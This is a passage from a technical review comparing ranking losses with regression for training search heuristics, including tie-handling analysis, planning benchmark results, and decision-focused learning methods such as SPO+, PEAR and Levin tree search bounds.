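Helmert and Röger conclude that refining the heuristic beyond a certain point is "basically fruitless" unless it becomes perfect. This applies to searches that must prove their plan is optimal. Planners that accept any valid plan solved all 20 standard Gripper problems in a few milliseconds, while the optimal planners of the time solved no more than eight. The theorem also concerns a heuristic that is too low by the same amount almost everywhere. A perfect ranking could lead A* to a 47-action plan in 47 expansions, but this would not prove the plan optimal.

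Changing the search can help more than improving the estimate. In the 2007 version, Helmert and Röger note that a planner can solve Gripper problems of any size in polynomial time if it treats the balls as interchangeable.

### Learning from one, two or seventy paths

The pair-counting loss of Chrestien and colleagues does not count ties. On the grid, h* therefore has zero loss for each of the 70 paths, even though A* may expand all 24 cells when it uses h*.

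The logistic version does penalise ties, by ln 2 ≈ 0.69 each. The path that goes left first has 26 pairs over its eight steps, so h* has a loss of 26 × 0.69 ≈ 18 on that path. The loss has a nonzero slope at a tie, so training lowers the scores of cells on the path and raises those of other cells.

The result of training depends on which paths are in the data. Chrestien and colleagues trained a table of 25 scores, all starting at zero, on one path, on two, and on all 70. After training on only the left-first path, A* follows that path without any ties.

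The second training set added the path that goes down first. The two examples conflict, because each requires its own first cell to rank ahead of the other's. If r is the difference between the two scores, this pair of comparisons contributes

log(1 + e^r) + log(1 + e^(−r))

which is lowest at r = 0, where it equals 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39. Training on one path can bring the loss as close to zero as one likes, but with both paths it cannot fall below 1.39. The trained table gives both cells a score of 80.14.

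A* needs eight expansions however it breaks this tie. Whichever cell it takes first, the next cell on that path has a score of −38.47, so the search continues along the path and never returns to the other cell. The search is efficient even though the tie means the table is not a perfect ranking. So when a problem has several optimal paths, a perfect ranking is sufficient but not necessary for an efficient search.

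If one path appears more often than the other, training breaks the tie in favour of the more common path. With three copies of the left-first path for each copy of the other, the loss from this comparison is lowest when the left cell is ahead by ln 3 ≈ 1.1. Regression on cost-to-goal avoids this conflict because all optimal paths give a state the same label. Both cells next to the start are labelled seven, since each is seven moves from the goal.

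With all 70 paths, the scores roughly follow the distance from the goal, but cells on more paths get slightly lower scores. These are the cells halfway between the start and the goal:

| Cell | Paths through it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Corner | 1 | 3.74 |
| Between corner and centre | 16 | 2.35 |
| Centre | 36 | 1.94 |

A* with these scores is strictly optimally efficient only if the search stops as soon as it generates the goal. Chrestien and colleagues report strict optimal efficiency, but their version of A* stops when it takes the goal off the open list. The goal's score is still 0, so its f is 8. The list also contains cells with a lower f, one as low as −203, and A* expands those before the goal. With the published scores, it needs 14 expansions instead of eight. Lowering the goal's score far enough would fix this.

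### Averaging over right answers

Conflicting examples do more harm when the estimator predicts a solution directly. Suppose a model learns to predict the agent's first move as a pair of numbers, with (−1, 0) for left and (0, −1) for down, and half of the examples show each move. Squared error is lowest at the average, (−0.5, −0.5), which means half a step left and half a step down. That isn't a legal move, even though the moves in the examples are both correct.

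*Neural Learning of One-of-Many Solutions for Combinatorial Problems in Structured Output Spaces* (Nandwani, Jindal and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem in networks that predict all parts of a solution at once and independently. In its simplest example, every input has two correct outputs, (0, 1) and (1, 0), and training minimizes the sum of the cross-entropy losses for both. The loss is lowest when the network assigns a probability of 0.5 to each value in each position, which does not identify either solution.

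A network that gave a correct answer would have a higher loss than one that always predicts 0.5. Suppose it predicts (0, 1) with a probability of 0.99 for each value. Its loss is 0.02 when the recorded answer is (0, 1) and 9.21 when it is (1, 0), for an average of 4.6. The network that always predicts 0.5 has a loss of 1.39, so training favours it.

A Sudoku with 16 digits filled in may have as many as 10,000 solutions, and two of them can differ in 61 of the 81 cells. Nandwani and colleagues tested an existing neural Sudoku solver that had been trained on puzzles with a single solution. It solved 96% of new puzzles of that kind but fewer than 25% of those with several solutions, so high accuracy on problems with one solution need not carry over to problems with many. The drop can't be due to averaging over conflicting answers in training, because each training puzzle had only one answer.

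One remedy is to calculate the loss for every known solution and train only on the one closest to the network's current prediction. In the two-answer example, a network that leans slightly towards (0, 1) would learn to predict (0, 1), with no penalty for ignoring (1, 0). Nandwani and colleagues found that this worked much better than adding up the losses, but always taking the closest solution can be a poor choice for the training set as a whole. Their final method trains a second network to choose which solution the first one learns from. On three kinds of puzzle, including Sudoku, it raised accuracy by up to 21 percentage points over simpler baselines.

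A model can also predict the parts of a solution one at a time. Once it has output 0 for the first position, it can predict 1 for the second with certainty. Nandwani and colleagues note that such models can represent this dependence between positions, though they run more slowly because the steps must happen in order.

### Ties in linear problems

In a linear problem, a tie occurs when the predicted costs fall on the boundary between two cones. Suppose two roads have true costs of 1 and 3, and a model predicts 2 for both. The regret is 0 if the driver takes the first road and 2 if they take the second, so the prediction alone doesn't determine the regret. Liu therefore defines the chosen decision with a fixed tie-breaking rule.

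The choice of tie-breaking rule matters if regret is the training loss. A model that predicts a cost of zero for everything makes all decisions tie. If the loss assumed that the decision-maker always picked the best of the tied options, this model would have zero regret on every case without having learned anything. Elmachtoub and Grigas avoid this by assuming that the decision-maker picks the worst of the tied options.

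Ties in the true costs are harmless for a single decision. If both roads really cost 1, either choice has zero regret, even if a prediction error changes which one the driver takes. But a search can explore many of the tied options before it finishes, using an expansion on each.

A loss that compares decisions instead of their costs can penalise a choice that is just as good. On the grid, the left-first and down-first paths have the same cost but no moves in common. If the training data contain only the left-first path, a loss that counts mismatched moves gives the down-first path the worst possible score, although its regret is zero.

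Averaging is also harmless in some linear problems. If a firm can divide its goods between two equally cheap roads, sending half by each costs the same as sending everything by one, so the average of the two optimal decisions is optimal too. But a single lorry has to take one road or the other, and a prediction halfway between them doesn't determine which road it should take.

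## Do heuristics trained to rank beat heuristics trained by regression?

Heuristics trained to rank usually solve more new problems than heuristics trained by regression on the same solved problems. The size of this advantage depends heavily on the search algorithm and the network. Some of it comes from the extra training states that ranking losses include, which regression can also use. On the main current benchmark, planners trained by regression do at least as well as those trained to rank.

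### Eight domains, two searches

Chrestien and colleagues compared the losses on eight kinds of problem. For the three grid problems (Sokoban, mazes with teleports and sliding-tile puzzles), they used a network with convolution and attention layers, which processes the grid much like an image. For the other five, which are standard planning domains (Blocksworld, Ferry, N-Puzzle, Spanner and Elevators), they used STRIPS-HGN, a network that works on a graph of the problem's facts and actions.

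Within each domain, the networks were trained on the same solved problems, and only the loss differed. The grid problems tested whether a heuristic works on harder cases than it was trained on. In Sokoban, for example, the networks were trained on 20,000 mazes with three boxes and tested on mazes with up to seven. In the other domains, a random half of the problems was used for training and a quarter for testing. Each search had ten minutes on a grid problem but only five seconds on the others, a limit that Chrestien and colleagues chose to bring out differences between the losses.

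The table gives the percentage of test problems solved for 12 of the 16 test sets. The ranking columns use the version of the loss designed for that search.

| Problems | A*, squared error | A*, ranking | GBFS, squared error | GBFS, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ferry | 92 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| N-Puzzle | 83 | 89 | 89 | 89 |
| Spanner | 84 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
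| Elevators | 36 | 91 | 76 | 85 |
| Sokoban, 3 boxes | 97 | 99 | 95 | 100 |
| Sokoban, 6 boxes | 51 | 76 | 51 | 71 |
| Sokoban, 7 boxes | 42 | 55 | 43 | 49 |
| Mazes, 50 × 50 | 87 | 92 | 84 | 90 |
| Mazes, 60 × 60 | 32 | 49 | 34 | 48 |
| Sliding puzzle, 5 × 5 | 80 | 88 | 84 | 87 |
| Sliding puzzle, 7 × 7 | 32 | 39 | 32 | 36 |

Chrestien and colleagues write that the ranking losses are "always better" than squared error. With A*, this is true on all 16 test sets. With GBFS, ranking wins on 12 and ties on four. When they ran GBFS with heuristics trained on the A* version of the ranking loss, these solved 98% of the Ferry problems, while squared error solved 100%. This exception is trivial because Ferry has only about 12 test problems, so one failed search in one of the three training runs lowers the average by almost three points.

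The largest gap, on Elevators, depends on the choice of search. Heuristics trained with squared error solve only 36% of these problems with A* but 76% with GBFS. When any valid plan will do, a planner can use whichever search suits its heuristic, so it is fairer to compare the best result for each loss. The best ranking result is 92%, from GBFS using a heuristic trained with the A* ranking loss, so the gap shrinks from 55 points to 16. On Sokoban with six boxes and on the largest mazes, changing the search barely improves the squared-error results, and ranking keeps a clear lead.

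Training on squared error is probably a bigger disadvantage in A* because slight underestimates of h* make A* expand many extra nodes, while the A* ranking loss takes g into account during training.

On Elevators, A* also makes far fewer expansions with the ranking loss, averaging 33 compared with 657 with squared error. The paper doesn't specify which problems these averages cover. If each average includes only the problems solved with that heuristic, the 657 comes from the 36% of problems solved with squared error. Those are probably the easier ones, so a comparison on the same problems would show an even larger gap. If the averages include failed searches, the 657 partly depends on how many expansions those searches made before the five-second limit.

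Chrestien and colleagues say they averaged plan length only over problems that every variant solved. A* found shorter plans with ranking on Elevators (16.1 actions against 17.9) but longer ones on N-Puzzle (19.2 against 17.5), so ranking had no consistent effect on plan length.

### Separating the loss from the training states

The squared-error loss used only the states on each solution path, while the ranking losses also used states one move off it. The experiment therefore changed both the form of the loss and the set of training states.

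Another loss in the experiment helps separate these changes. It only requires each state on the path to score lower than the one before it, so it uses the same states as squared error.

| Search and problems | Squared error | Ranking, path states only | Ranking, with neighbouring states |
|---|---|---|---|
| A*, Elevators | 36% | 75% | 91% |
| A*, Sokoban, 6 boxes | 51% | 59% | 76% |
| A*, 60 × 60 mazes | 32% | 35% | 49% |
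| GBFS, Elevators | 76% | 79% | 85% |
| GBFS, Sokoban, 6 boxes | 51% | 56% | 71% |
| GBFS, 60 × 60 mazes | 34% | 36% | 48% |

On Elevators with A*, ranking the path states alone accounts for 39 of the 55 points gained. In the other five rows, most of the gain appears only when neighbouring states are included. The comparison is cleaner for GBFS, because the full A* loss also adds g to the scores and the path-only loss does not. Over the 12 test sets where GBFS did better with ranking than with squared error, the path-only loss gained an average of 2.4 points over squared error, and including the neighbours added another 5.0.

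Chrestien and colleagues tested another loss that includes neighbouring states but also keeps each score between h* and 2h*. Heuristics trained with it solved 66% of Elevators problems with A* and 67% with GBFS, which is worse than squared error with GBFS. The loss only requires that some neighbour of each path state score at least 1 lower than the state itself. A neighbour off the path with a score that is far too low meets this requirement, so the loss doesn't correct the kind of error that leads a search off the path. The result is therefore weak evidence that regression-like losses gain little from extra states.

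The experiment lacks a control in which the squared-error heuristic is also trained on the neighbouring states, with their true costs-to-goal as labels. Without it, we can't tell how much of ranking's lead would remain if both heuristics were trained on the same states.

The closest evidence comes from Hadar and colleagues, whose squared-error networks did much better on the Rubik's Cube when trained on states from searches instead of random ones. Regression can also gain a lot from better training states, but their experiment had no ranking loss, so it doesn't show which loss works better with them.

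### Identical states for both losses

An older paper, *Learning to Rank for Synthesizing Planning Heuristics* (2016), did give both losses the same states. It compared two linear models, ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) and RankSVM, which penalises putting pairs of states in the wrong order. Both used only states on solution paths, from at most ten training problems per domain. Their inputs were counts of actions, and of pairs of related actions, in a rough plan produced by an existing heuristic such as FF, which estimates distance to the goal by solving a simplified version of the problem.

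The table shows the results with FF and pairs of actions. The error is the root mean squared error.

| Domain | Solved, regression | Solved, ranking | Error, regression | Error, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevators | 15 | 34 | 3.8 | 418.8 |
| Transport | 4 | 20 | 27.6 | 162.1 |
| Parking | 2 | 8 | 4.3 | 18.3 |
| No-mystery | 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 39.4 |

On Elevators, the ranking model's error was about 110 times as large as the regression model's, yet GBFS solved more than twice as many problems with the ranking model. This is strong evidence that the form of the loss can matter even when the training states are the same, at least for simple models.

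Part of the reason is that a search never compares states from different problems. Suppose the true distance is 1.2 times the length of the rough plan in small problems and twice that length in large ones. No single multiple fits both, but any positive multiple puts the states of each problem in the right order. A regression model uses some of its few weights to fit differences between problems, which can worsen its ordering within a problem.

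Rank correlation can also fail to predict how many problems a heuristic will solve. In the No-mystery domain, the ranking model's rank correlation with the true distances was 0.997, where 1 is a perfect order, but it solved no more problems than the regression model. The domain has many dead ends, but the correlation was measured only on states along solution paths, which contain no dead ends.

Adding successor states from off the path slightly worsened the results, whereas Chrestien and colleagues later found the opposite. The 2016 explanation was that these states improve local accuracy but reduce global accuracy. A linear model with a few dozen weights may be unable to achieve both, while a neural network has more capacity to do so.

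### Larger tests in 2024

Hao, Trevizan and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding GBFS through Learned Pairwise Rankings*, ran a larger comparison on the ten domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition's learning track. Each domain has 90 test problems, many far larger than the training problems. They trained each network by regression on h*, with Chrestien and colleagues' ranking loss, or with a new ranking method.

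The new method compares each state on the path only with its parent and its siblings. The other comparisons follow from these, because if s2 must score lower than s1, and s1 lower than t, then s2 must also score lower than t. For a 20-move plan with 12 successors per state, the new method needs 240 pairs, while the loss of Chrestien and colleagues uses about 2,300.

The new method also uses squared error, but applies it to the order of two states. The network takes a pair of states and outputs a number whose sign shows which should come first, and training penalises the squared difference between that number and the correct answer. So squared error can work well for ranking if the target is an order rather than a distance.

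Chen and Thiébaux compared regression and ranking in numeric planning, where states include quantities such as fuel or remaining capacity. They used eight domains with 90 test problems each. Their linear model used support vector regression, which ignores errors below a set size, and their graph network used squared error.

All these searches used GBFS. Hao and colleagues allowed 30 minutes per problem, and Chen and Thiébaux allowed five. The table shows the number of problems solved:

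| Model | Test problems | Regression | Chrestien and colleagues' loss | New ranking method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOSE, a graph network | 900 | 345 | 389 | 421 |
| STRIPS-HGN | 900 | 233 | 111 | 307 |
| Linear model, numeric planning | 720 | 379 | not tested | 445 |
| Graph network, numeric planning | 720 | 319 | not tested | 326 |

The new ranking methods have the highest total in every row, but their advantage varies by domain and difficulty. With GOOSE, the new method solved more problems than regression in six domains and the same number in four. Blocksworld and Spanner accounted for 48 of the 76 extra problems. Most of the gain was on medium-sized problems, where the number solved rose from 77 to 137 out of 300. On the hardest 300, it rose only from 16 to 18.

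When used to train STRIPS-HGN, the loss of Chrestien and colleagues did much worse than regression, although their own experiment used a version of the same network. Training failed to converge on Blocksworld and Ferry. Even without those two domains, heuristics trained with the loss solved 111 problems, while those trained by regression solved 183. Hao and colleagues attribute the poor result partly to the network's slow training and the large number of pairs. They also used different test problems and the original network, whereas Chrestien and colleagues used an improved version.

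In numeric planning, the linear model's gain from ranking comes from one domain, Childsnack, where ranking solved all 90 problems and regression solved 22. On the other seven domains together, ranking solved 355 and regression 357. Counting each model and domain separately, ranking did better in eight cases, worse in four and the same in four. The gain on Childsnack is valuable, but it doesn't show that ranking is better in general.

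These comparisons have the same flaw as the 2023 experiment, because only the ranking methods learned from siblings of the path states. Chen and Thiébaux list this extra training data and ranking's looser constraints on the scores among the likely reasons for ranking's advantage.

None of the networks that Hao and colleagues tested in 2024 solved as many problems as FF, a heuristic from 2001 that involves no learning. GBFS solved 430 of the 900 problems with FF and 421 with the best network. With that network, the search generally expanded fewer states and found lower-cost plans, but evaluating each state took longer. Learned heuristics have since beaten FF's result on this benchmark.

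### The case for regression

Ranking losses of this kind need a solution path for every training problem, so a planner must already be able to solve those problems. Regression can start without any solutions by using value iteration, where each label is the cost of a move plus the network's own estimate for the next state. The goal has a label of 0, and accurate values spread outwards from there as training continues. This method needs numbers that can be added to costs, which a ranking does not provide.

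DeepCubeA, the 2019 system that Hadar and colleagues built their experiments on, used value iteration with squared error. They describe it as the first machine-learning method to solve the Rubik's Cube, the 35-tile sliding puzzle and Lights Out reliably without human guidance. In their tests, even the network trained on random states solved all 200 test cubes when the search expanded 100 or more states at a time. It left cubes unsolved only when the search expanded one state at a time.

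The 35-tile puzzle is the same size as the 6 × 6 puzzles in Chrestien and colleagues' experiment, where A* solved 51% using a heuristic trained with the ranking loss. Hadar and colleagues' networks, all trained with squared error, solved nearly all of their 35-tile puzzles. These results don't compare the losses fairly, because the ranking network learned from 20,000 solved 5 × 5 puzzles and had to generalise to a larger board, while each of the other networks learned from about ten billion states on a board of the right size. But they do show that a heuristic trained with squared error can solve large puzzles given enough suitable training data.

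Aichmüller and colleagues also train with squared error, using states from the planner's own searches. When a search finds a solution, the number of moves remaining in that solution caps each state's label. On 1,000 Sokoban problems with four boxes, weighted A* with this network solved every problem with an average of 207 expansions, while DeepCubeA, trained on the same problems, needed 1,050. The new planner needs 972 when it expands 32 states at a time, as some of the earlier systems did, which removes much of the difference.

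The same method failed completely on the 24-tile puzzle. Training began with an uninformed network on difficult problems, and no search reached a goal, so the network had no solutions to learn from. Value iteration can avoid this by generating training states with random moves backwards from the goal. An older planner in the comparison, which increased its search budget whenever it failed during training, solved all 1,000 test puzzles.

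### Planners in 2025 and 2026

The 2023 competition benchmark allows a rough comparison of recent planners. The usual baseline is LAMA, a 2010 planner that does no learning. It combines several heuristics and other search techniques, while most of the learned planners rely on a single network or linear model.

LazyLifted, the planner from *Leveraging Action Relational Structures for Integrated Learning and Planning*, trains a linear model to rank. Two of the other entries, Distincter and Lifted HER, come from the comparison by Aichmüller and colleagues. Distincter learns from exact costs-to-goal and skips states that are equivalent by symmetry. Lifted HER uses reinforcement learning and treats the goals it happens to reach in failed attempts as if they had been the intended ones.

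| Planner | Trained on | Average share solved |
|---|---|---|
| Distincter | Exact costs-to-goal | 65.5% |
| LAMA | No training | 62.5% |
| Aichmüller and colleagues, best action at each step | Estimates from its own searches | 62.0% |
| Lifted HER | Estimates from its own attempts | 61.7% |
| LazyLifted, best version on this benchmark | Order of states | 60.0% |
| Aichmüller and colleagues, weighted A* | Estimates from its own searches | 47.1% |

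The planners ran with different limits on time and expansions, so differences of a few points mean little. Distincter also uses symmetry pruning, so its result cannot be credited to regression alone. Still, a planner trained on exact costs has the highest average here, and the one trained to rank is a few points lower.

The search method matters more than the loss for some of these planners. For example, the network of Aichmüller and colleagues did much worse when it guided weighted A*, which depends on comparing states across the open list. Ranking losses directly train a network to make such comparisons, so they might help, but Aichmüller and colleagues didn't test one.

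LazyLifted provides the best evidence for ranking among the recent planners, although its developers give no figures for the regression version they rejected. With ordinary state-by-state search, its best version solved 540 of the 900 competition problems, compared with 516 for WL-GOOSE, until then the strongest learned heuristic, and 558 for LAMA. These differences don't isolate the effect of the loss, because LazyLifted also represents the problems differently.

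Another version of LazyLifted avoids evaluating thousands of successors at once by choosing each action in stages, such as first deciding to move a block and then deciding which one. It solved only 495 of the competition problems, but it did much better on 450 additional problems with very large numbers of possible actions. Over all 1,350 problems, it solved 824, compared with 789 for LAMA and 714 for WL-GOOSE.

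Changing the loss would not fix every weakness of learned planners. In Aichmüller and colleagues' comparison, LAMA solved all the Satellite problems and 79% of the Rovers problems, while the learned planners solved at most 61% and 50%. Aichmüller and colleagues attribute this gap to the inability of graph networks and similar models to distinguish some states that matter in these domains.

Speed is another obstacle. On the harder levels of PushWorld, a puzzle similar to Sokoban, weighted A* with Aichmüller and colleagues' network used about 30 times fewer expansions than LAMA. But it solved only 48 problems to LAMA's 60, and averaged 576 seconds per solved problem, compared with 41 for LAMA. Because of the same trade-off, the learned admissible heuristics of Barral and colleagues did worse in every domain than two faster heuristics that use no learning.

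## Is it better to train on the decision or to predict well first?

Ranking losses match a heuristic's training more closely to its use in search. Decision-focused learning goes further and trains a predictor to lower the task loss of decisions based on its predictions. The alternative is to fit the predictor as accurately as possible first, then optimise the decision.

Training on the decision tends to produce better decisions when the model is misspecified and there is plenty of data for a single, stable task. Predicting well first tends to work better when the model is close to correct, when data are scarce, or when the task may change. It also usually takes less computation.

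### Putting the errors where they do no harm

When a model is misspecified, least squares minimizes its total squared error, while training on the decision can shift the errors to where they don't affect the choice. The snow example, in which the fixed road has a cost of 1 and the model has to be a straight line, shows the difference.

| Snow | True cost | Least-squares line | Line trained on the decision |
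|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.1 | −1.4 |
| Light | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Heavy | 5.0 | 4.3 | 3.0 |

The least-squares line leads the driver to avoid the lower-cost road in light snow. The other line has about three times the mean squared error (2.95 against 0.98) but always leads to the right choice. A forecast cost of −1.4 is absurd but harmless, because the driver should take that road on those days anyway.

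With enough data, minimising regret finds the best decision rule that a family of models allows, even if the family is misspecified. Hu and colleagues, who favour predicting first in many cases, say this may be the main reason to train on the decision. This advantage matters most when people need a simple model they can inspect, such as a shallow decision tree.

A more flexible model could also fix the problem, but it needs more data. Elmachtoub and Grigas compared linear models with random forests (averages of many decision trees) on shortest-path problems. With 5,000 training cases and highly nonlinear costs, the random forests did about as well as a linear model trained with SPO+, their surrogate for regret. With 100 or 1,000 cases, the forests did worse in nearly every setting.

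### How SPO+ provides a slope

Regret gives gradient descent nothing to follow, because it stays constant until the decision changes. SPO+ replaces it with

SPO+(ĉ, c) = maxₓ [(c − 2ĉ)·x] + 2ĉ·x(c) − c·x(c)

where the maximum is over all allowed decisions x. To see that this is an upper bound on regret, split the true cost of the chosen decision into two parts:

c·x(ĉ) = (c − 2ĉ)·x(ĉ) + 2ĉ·x(ĉ)

We can write c·x(ĉ) as (c − 2ĉ)·x(ĉ) + 2ĉ·x(ĉ). The first term is at most the maximum of (c − 2ĉ)·x over all decisions x. The second is at most 2ĉ·x(c), because x(ĉ) minimizes ĉ·x. Subtracting the optimal value c·x(c) from both sides of the resulting inequality gives the bound.

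SPO+ is convex in the prediction ĉ. For any fixed x, the expression (c − 2ĉ)·x is linear in ĉ, and the maximum of linear functions is convex. The remaining terms are linear or constant. With a linear model, every local minimum of the training loss is therefore a global minimum.

Training on route choices proceeds as follows:

1. Before training starts, solve every past case with its true costs to find the best route, x(c).
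2. Predict the costs ĉ, then solve the case with the costs 2ĉ − c. These are the costs that would result from doubling the prediction error.
3. If the best route is still x(c), leave the prediction alone. Otherwise, lower the predicted costs of roads that are only in x(c) and raise those of roads that are only in the other route.
4. Change the model's parameters in the direction that moves its predictions this way.

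SPO+ therefore stops correcting a prediction once the decision would survive an error twice as large. On the day with light snow, when the true cost is 0.8 and the fixed road costs 1, this happens at a prediction of 0.9:

| Predicted cost | Squared error | Regret | SPO+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1.4 | 0.36 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

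Between 1.1 and 1.4, regret is flat but SPO+ slopes, so training on SPO+ lowers the prediction. A prediction of 0 has a large squared error but no SPO+ loss. In the snow example, the line trained on the decision has zero SPO+ loss on all three kinds of day. In yes-or-no classification, SPO+ equals the hinge loss, which support vector machines use in place of the count of wrong labels.

Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that SPO+ is consistent if the costs have a positive density everywhere and are symmetric around their average, the average has a single best decision, and there is more than one decision to choose from. The average slope of SPO+ at a prediction ĉ is twice the difference between the average of x(c) and the average of x(2ĉ − c). If ĉ is the average cost, symmetry gives 2ĉ − c the same distribution as c. The two averages are then equal, so the slope is zero and the average cost minimises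 SPO+.

The reason to prefer SPO+ to squared error is that it may lead to better decisions when the model is misspecified. Consistency guarantees don't apply in that case, and only experiments can show whether SPO+ does better. Consistency itself doesn't favor SPO+, because squared error is consistent under weaker conditions.

### Projecting the prediction error

*Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) introduces PEAR, a method that calculates the slope of regret from the prediction error. The paper starts with problems whose objective is curved, such as a portfolio with a penalty for risk. The solutions to these problems change gradually with the predictions, so regret has a useful slope.

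A constraint is active if the solution is right at its limit. As long as the same constraints remain active, the solution can move only in directions that keep it at those limits. The paper proves that

slope of regret = P(ĉ − c), with P = H⁻¹ − H⁻¹Jᵀ(JH⁻¹Jᵀ)⁻¹JH⁻¹

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the objective, and each row of J is an active constraint. The gradient of squared error is proportional to ĉ − c. Multiplying this error by P rescales it by the curvature and removes every component that can't change the solution.

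For example, an investor divides a budget among three funds, H is the identity matrix, and the errors in the three predicted costs are 4, 1 and 1. The shares must add up to one, so an error common to all three funds can't change the split. Subtracting the average error of 2 leaves 2, −1 and −1. If the portfolio holds none of the third fund, that share is at its lower limit of zero, and the projected error becomes 1.5, −1.5 and 0.

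The last case also shows a weakness. The predicted cost of the third fund is too high, which may be why the portfolio leaves the fund out, but the slope does not correct this error until the set of active constraints changes.

In a linear problem, the solution is usually at a corner, where the active constraints leave it no direction to move in, so the projected error is zero. PEAR adds a small quadratic term to create curvature. It also adds back some of the error that the projection removed, scaled to a tenth of the size of the projected error. Restoring this error helps when the projected error is small, but not when it is exactly zero, because the amount added back is then zero too.

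### Benchmark results

The paper tests PEAR on shortest paths across a 5 × 5 grid and on a knapsack problem, where the task is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. All methods train a linear model on 1,000 cases. The true costs or values are polynomials in the features, so a higher degree makes the model more misspecified. The table shows regret as a percentage of the optimal value, averaged over five runs.

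| Problem | Degree | Squared error | SPO+ | PEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 2 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| | 4 | 1.97 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| | 6 | 6.56 | 2.28 | 2.14 |
| | 8 | 15.43 | 4.40 | 4.25 |
| Knapsack | 2 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| | 4 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| | 6 | 1.72 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| | 8 | 2.29 | 0.76 | 0.44 |

At degree 2 the choice of loss hardly matters. At degree 8, training on the decision cuts regret by more than two thirds on shortest paths and by up to four fifths on the knapsack. On shortest paths, the differences between SPO+ and PEAR are smaller than the variation between runs. PEAR has a clearer lead on the knapsack, but SPO+ reached the ten-minute training limit at every degree and might have improved with more time.

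Noise narrows the gap. When random factors between 0.5 and 1.5 multiply the costs in the degree-8 shortest-path problem, regret is 20.7% with squared error, 10.5% with SPO+ and 10.4% with PEAR. Part of this regret is unavoidable with any method.

The evidence from real data is weaker. On portfolios of large American companies, regret was 90.8% with squared error and 85.4% with PEAR, but PEAR's regret had a standard deviation of 6.9 points across the five runs. The portfolios chosen with PEAR also earned higher returns, though the test covers only the last fifth of the 2010–2024 data.

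### A loss that bounds search effort

Search has a counterpart to SPO+, a loss that is an upper bound on the number of expansions. It comes from Levin tree search, which replaces the heuristic with a policy that gives each possible move a probability. Multiplying the probabilities along a path to a state n gives π(n), the probability that the policy would follow that path. If d(n) is the number of moves on the path, the search always expands the state with the lowest d(n)/π(n). Orseau, Lelis and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, proved that it finds a goal n* within

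d(n*)/π(n*)

expansions. To see why, call this number C. The ratio d/π rises along every path, so before reaching the goal the search only takes states whose ratio is at most C. These states form a tree, and each state n at the end of a branch has d(n) ≤ Cπ(n). Apart from the start, the tree has at most as many states as the sum of d(n) over its branch ends. The probabilities of the branch ends add up to at most 1, so this sum is at most C. The start adds one expansion, but the goal doesn't need one, so the total is still at most C.

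If the policy gives each move of a ten-move solution a probability of 0.9, the bound is 29 expansions. At 0.5 per move it is 10,240.

Adding up this bound over solved training problems gives a loss that is smooth in the policy's probabilities, so gradient descent can minimize it directly. It differs from cross-entropy, the usual loss for imitating solutions. Suppose two problems each have a ten-move solution. One policy gives both solutions a probability of 0.01, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.001. Both policies have the same cross-entropy, but the bounds add up to 2,000 expansions for the first and 10,100 for the second.

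The bound may be far above the actual number of expansions, and it doesn't measure solution quality. Performance also depends on the choice of model, even when the loss is the same. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2023) shows that the loss is convex for a family of models from data compression. On the 24-tile puzzle, searches with these models solved every test problem in a fraction of a second, while searches with a neural network trained on the same loss failed on most of them.

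### Predicting first with a correct model

If the model is correct, training on the decision can do worse than predicting first. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) studies smooth nonlinear problems in which the model describes the whole distribution of the unknown quantities. One approach fits the distribution by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the data most probable, and then optimises. Integrated training instead chooses the parameters whose decisions would have performed best on the data.

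With a correct model and enough data, estimating first provably has lower regret than integrated training in the sense of stochastic dominance. For any given amount, its regret is no more likely to exceed that amount than the regret of integrated training, which is a stronger result than a lower average. The ordering reverses when the model is misspecified.

The newsvendor problem shows both cases. Each unit costs 2 and each lost sale costs 10, so the best order is the 80th percentile of demand. Suppose the seller knows that demand is exponentially distributed but doesn't know its mean, μ. The 80th percentile is then 1.61μ. A seller who estimates the mean first orders 1.61 times the average of n past demands. With integrated training, the seller in effect orders the 80th percentile of those past demands.

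With many observations, the variance of the order is about 2.59μ²/n when estimating first and 4μ²/n with integrated training. Regret is roughly proportional to the squared error of the order, so every percentile of regret is about 54% higher with integrated training. The general proof similarly uses the fact that regret is approximately quadratic in the error of the estimated parameters, which maximum likelihood makes as small as possible with enough data.

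Now suppose demand is spread evenly between 40 and 60, but the seller still assumes an exponential distribution. Estimating first gives a mean of 50 and an order of about 80, which costs 161. The best order is 56, which costs 116. Integrated training finds this order by setting the mean to about 35, a poor estimate of average demand.

If the model is only slightly wrong, the better method depends on the amount of data. Suppose mean demand is 50 and the true distribution is close enough to exponential that the two variances barely change. If estimating first gives an order that is off by 5 units however much data there is, integrated training becomes better after about 140 observations. If the order is off by only 1 unit, it takes about 3,500. So when data are scarce, a slightly wrong model is not enough reason to train on the decision.

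### The information that regret discards

Training on regret discards much of the information in the data. If the driver's model predicts a cost of 1.3 for a road that turns out to cost 1.9, regret is zero, because the fixed road was the right choice either way. Training on squared error would still use this case to correct the model. Liu points out that discarding this information helps when the model is misspecified but makes learning less efficient when the model is correct. In the snow example, the high cost on days with heavy snow pulls the least-squares line away from the right choice in light snow. If costs did follow a straight line, those days would help locate the point where the driver should switch roads.

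Hu and colleagues measured the effect in their single-threshold example, where the model is correct except for a constant shift. Least squares estimates the shift from the average error over all the data. Direct regret minimisation compares thresholds only by the decisions they would have led to, so two thresholds between the same neighbouring data points score the same. In 500 simulations at each sample size n, regret fell as about 1/n^(2/3) with direct minimisation, compared with 1/n for least squares. At these rates, a hundred times as much data cuts regret by a factor of 100 with least squares and about 22 with direct minimisation.

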